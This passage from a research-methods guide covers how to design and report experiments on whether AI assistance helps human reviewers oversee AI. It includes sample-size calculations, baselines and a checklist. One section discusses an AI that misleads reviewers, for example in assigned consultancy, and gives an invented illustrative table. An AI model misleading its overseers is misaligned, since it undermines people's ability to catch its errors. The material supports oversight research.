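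Telling reviewers to trust the AI less might reduce reliance loss, but reducing discrimination loss takes better information about when the AI is wrong. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the LSAT part of Bansal's experiment and found that reliance loss was very small and almost all of the shortfall was discrimination loss. People followed the AI too often, but a general warning about over-reliance would have helped them little.

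The benchmark can also help researchers avoid running an experiment that has little chance of success. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, even an ideal decision-maker would have scored only slightly higher than the AI alone, so it would have been almost impossible to show complementarity, however well the assistant worked. Researchers can find this out in advance by running a pilot that collects separate answers from people and the AI.

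To calculate the benchmark, researchers need each person's answer from before they saw the AI's. The benchmark is also easy to overestimate from limited data. If every case is unique, a simple calculation treats each one as its own category with a known answer, which makes the benchmark the same as the oracle. Guo and colleagues therefore also give a lower estimate, which they calculate by grouping similar cases and checking the result on data left out of the grouping. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures how much useful information the person's decisions contain that the AI's lack, and vice versa.

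### Giving participants a problem they can solve

Researchers often conclude that people are biased or rely too much on AI, even though they didn't give participants the information needed to decide better. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (later retitled *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*), Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in principle.

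To show the problem, they describe an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights after seeing an AI's prediction of delays. Participants know that the AI is right 80% of the time and see its confidence figure, but nobody tells them how often flights are delayed or exactly what the figure means. Even a perfectly rational participant could not work out the chance of a delay. If explanations led people to follow more of the AI's wrong predictions, researchers could report that, but could not call it a failure of reasoning.

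Hullman and colleagues recommend telling participants how their answers will be scored and using that scoring for both pay and analysis. If reviewers lose $5 for missing an error and $1 for a false alarm, they should flag anything with more than a one-in-six chance of being wrong. If the researchers then analyse plain accuracy, where the cut-off is one in two, sensible reviewers will look too suspicious.

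Their other main recommendation, to give people the background odds, is harder to follow in oversight. Real reviewers may not know how often an advanced AI is wrong, so telling them makes a test less realistic. Researchers can reasonably omit the error rate if they want to know how many errors people catch, but they should provide it if they want to explain why people missed the rest.

### Counting the AI errors that people catch

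Overall accuracy can rise while people catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. In one of the seven clinical data sets that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, for example, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 video clips of the bowel, first alone and then with advice from a real AI tool. The AI was right 72.9% of the time.

| Correct diagnoses | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,580 diagnoses | 8,131 (76.9%) | 8,490 (80.2%) | +359 |
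| The 7,715 where the AI was right | 6,637 (86.0%) | 7,291 (94.5%) | +654 |
| The 2,865 where the AI was wrong | 1,494 (52.1%) | 1,199 (41.8%) | −295 |

This team met the usual standards for success. It scored 3.4 points higher than the endoscopists alone, made 15% fewer errors, and also outscored the AI. But where the AI was wrong, the endoscopists gave a fifth fewer correct diagnoses after seeing its advice. The advice does more good than harm only if a mistake that the AI also made is less than 2.2 times as harmful as one that it would have avoided (654 ÷ 295). In oversight, repeating the AI's errors could easily be more harmful than that.

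Shi and colleagues found the same pattern in tasks closer to oversight. In one form of help, the AI split a task into parts, filled in the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the person. People's majority answers were right 64.5% of the time with this help and 62.5% without it. But on items the AI got wrong when tested alone, the help lowered majority accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8%. For detailed agent plans that were unsafe, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 84.9%. One likely reason is that the AI left people little to do. On a set of questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the parts. The researchers caution that these comparisons are observational, so differences between the groups could explain part of the change.

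Studies should therefore publish the raw counts behind a table like the endoscopists', with absolute and relative gains side by side. They should also count false alarms separately, because reviewers who flag everything will catch every error. When people answer before seeing the AI's answer, researchers can also report how often those people were right to overrule it. The endoscopists who kept their own diagnosis against the AI's advice were right 79% of the time. The radiologists reading knee scans were right in only 46% of such cases, so they would have been slightly more accurate if they had never overruled the AI.

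### How many people and how many items

Suppose reviewers' scores have a standard deviation of 6 points and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a gain at the usual 5% significance level. For separate groups with and without AI:

People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ gain)²

Detecting a 5-point gain takes about 23 people per group, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 141. If scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, as they did among the ten people in Recchia's study who had only a search engine, detecting the 5-point gain takes about 90 people per group.

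These numbers apply only to the items tested, because they leave out how much the gain varies between items. On the LSAT questions in Bansal's experiment, the difference in gain between items the AI got right and items it got wrong is alone enough to produce a standard deviation of about 19 points across items. For the bowel videos, the same calculation gives about 8. The next table assumes 20 points, close to the higher estimate, and keeps the 6-point spread between people.

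| Number of items | People per group to detect 5 points | People per group to detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Any number, if only those items matter | 23 | 141 |
| 50 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 200 | 61 | No number is enough |
| 1,000 | 26 | 657 |
| 2,000 | 24 | 233 |

With 50 items, variation between items alone gives the measured gain a standard error of 2.8 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain, the study needs a total standard error of no more than 1.8 points, which it cannot reach by recruiting more people.

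No participant has to answer a thousand questions, though. Researchers can divide the items into sets and give each set to equal numbers of people in both groups. They can also control the largest known source of variation, which is the share of items the AI gets wrong. An AI can answer thousands of labelled items cheaply, which gives a good estimate of its error rate. Researchers can then choose test items with the same share of AI errors, so that an unusually easy or hard sample for the AI does not distort the gain. If this halved the spread between items from 20 points to 10, then 50 items would be as informative as 200 are in the table.

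A study of error detection needs many AI errors, and a 50-item test of an AI that is right 90% of the time contains only about five. Filling the test with errors would make people unusually suspicious. It is better to keep each person's test at the AI's natural error rate but give different people different errors.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold for new claims, p < 0.005 instead of 0.05. This would raise the 23 people per group to about 38 and the 141 to about 240. The stricter threshold reduces false positives but makes exaggeration worse in small studies, so researchers who adopt it need to publish their estimate and interval whether or not the result is significant.

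### When only a few experts are available

When experts are scarce, it is best to have each one work on some items with the AI and others without it, and to swap the two sets of items for other experts. If a person's two scores correlate at 0.5, detecting the 5-point gain takes about a dozen people in total instead of 46, though this again applies only to the items tested. Half of the experts should start with the AI and half without it, so that practice doesn't favour either condition.

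With fewer experts than that, researchers should ask a more modest question. METR's 16 developers were enough to rule out the speed-up they had predicted, but the size of the slowdown remained very uncertain. Counting how many of five experts did better with AI can't establish much, because even if AI made no difference, all five would do better or all five would do worse about 6% of the time. Researchers can still publish each expert's scores, limit their claims to those experts, and use a protocol that other teams can repeat so that the results can be pooled.

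*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) goes further, concluding after a trial run of a laboratory test with volunteers that studies of how much AI adds to people's skills should not pursue statistical power at all. It favors describing in detail how the AI changes what people do. For oversight, such a description could help in redesigning the assistant by showing how a reviewer came to miss an error. But it could not justify relying on the assistant, because it could not show whether the assistant helps reviewers catch more errors than it makes them miss.

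### If nobody would trust the AI to work alone

AI alone can seem an unfair baseline for oversight, where people are involved because nobody can trust the AI to judge itself. An AI might score well on questions with known answers and still mislead people later, which is a good reason not to remove people just because they score slightly lower than the AI on a test.

Researchers need the AI's score because without it they cannot tell whether reviewers are checking the AI's answers or copying them. If the AI alone and the assisted reviewers both score 90%, the reviewers may be copying everything, or they may be correcting some errors and adding as many of their own. Researchers can tell which by comparing the reviewers' answers with the AI's on each item. AI alone is therefore a valid baseline for oversight, even when nobody would deploy the AI without reviewers.

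The value of human protection needs its own test, in which the AI tries to mislead people. Assigned consultancy, where the AI sometimes has to defend a wrong answer, is one version. Suppose such a study produced these scores (invented):

| | Ordinary AI | Misleading AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90% | 20% |
| People with the AI | 87% | 50% |

Including people lowers accuracy by 3 points with the ordinary AI and raises it by 30 with the misleading one. On accuracy alone, including them is worthwhile if the chance that the AI is misleading is more than one in eleven. If a misleading AI's errors would be especially harmful, a much smaller chance is enough. A study that tests only the ordinary AI would miss the 30-point gain.

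A second AI model could also do the checking, so it is another baseline for human reviewers. Shi and colleagues provide some evidence in favor of people. On test items, choosing perfectly between the answers of a human majority and one of two AI models would have been right 78% to 79% of the time, compared with 75% for choosing perfectly between the two models. People's errors overlapped less with a model's errors than the two models' errors did with each other. But these scores assume that the correct answer is always chosen when either source gives it, and none of the rules the researchers tried captured the advantage consistently.

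### Small gains, costs and accountability

A yes-or-no test of complementarity ignores the size and cost of a gain. It also ignores who is accountable for the decision, as Ferrario and colleagues point out, and it can hide that the team does worse for some group of patients or users. If an AI made no errors in an evaluation, no team could beat it, so a team whose human member simply accepted the AI's answers would fail the test even though the process was reliable.

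These objections apply to using complementarity as a pass mark, but the comparison is still needed. Ferrario and colleagues still use it as one piece of evidence that a human-AI process is reliable. They also propose "efficient complementarity", which accounts for the time, training and monitoring that a gain requires. Researchers can largely address these objections by reporting the difference between the team and the better party alone, the uncertainty interval for that difference, the minutes spent per case and the results for important subgroups.

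Where a person must take responsibility, researchers can decide in advance how much worse a result they will accept, as the MASAI breast screening trial did. For example, they might accept a team that scores up to 1 point below the AI alone if it catches at least twice as many dangerous errors. They can then give accountability as a reason for including a person, but they should not count it as evidence that the person improves the decisions.

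### What the extra comparisons cost

Most of the stronger baselines need no extra participants. Once researchers have independent answers from unaided people, plus answers from assisted people and the AI to the same items, they can calculate how pooled votes, deference, fixed rules and oracle selection would score. Only equal-time and sham groups require more people.

Shi and colleagues paid online workers $15 for a session of about an hour. At that rate, the 46 people needed to detect a 5-point gain would cost $690, and the 282 needed for a 2-point gain would cost $4,230. At the $150 an hour that METR first paid its developers, 46 people would cost $6,900. Reliable answer keys may cost more than the participants, especially for work that only specialists can grade, but even the weakest accuracy comparison needs one.

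### What to report

Readers can't judge a human baseline without knowing how people worked. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on tests for AI models that interpret images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

Existing reporting standards cover much of what is missing. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items for medical AI to CONSORT, a widely used checklist for reporting randomised trials. These include the version of the system and how people interacted with it. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for AI companies' reports on chemical and biological risks, companies should report how many people took part in a human baseline, how researchers recruited them, their qualifications and what resources they could use. A company with no human baseline should explain why.

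*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds a template for claims, which should name the people and task, the kind of AI access, the outcome, the effect with its interval, the comparison condition, the period and the limits on generalising. For METR's first experiment, the claim would be that allowing 16 experienced open-source developers to use AI on their own projects in early 2025 made tasks take an estimated 19% longer (2% to 39%) than forbidding it, and that conclusions about other developers or newer tools would need new evidence. The template allows only one comparison condition, so a study of oversight should fill it in once for each baseline. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following these guidelines improves research.

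### A checklist and a minimum version

A study that aims to justify AI-assisted oversight should:

- state the decision it informs and choose the main comparison to match
- give unaided people equal time, pay and search tools, and check that they do not use AI
- score pooled human judgment at the same cost as the assisted review
- score the AI alone with its best prompt, and separately score the advice people saw
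- choose any combination rule on separate data
- measure expectations, and add a sham group if people rate their own performance
- tell participants how their answers will be scored
- calculate the sample of people and the sample of items before starting
- publish raw counts, both kinds of gain, and results split by whether the AI was right
- include some cases in which the AI misleads people

Researchers with a small budget can make a useful start with 46 people and 200 items that have reliable answers. Half of the people work with the AI and half without it, and each person answers 50 items. Every item then gets five or six unaided answers, enough for a majority vote. The researchers also record the AI's own answers, the advice it gave and how long people took. They use half of the items to choose a rule for combining answers and the other half to score it.

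This version can detect a 5-point gain over unaided people on those 200 items if scores vary by about 6 points between people. It is too small to establish the same gain on other items or to measure a 2-point lead over the AI. It would still show whether assisted people did better than a vote or the AI on this test, and how many of the AI's errors unaided people caught but assisted people missed.
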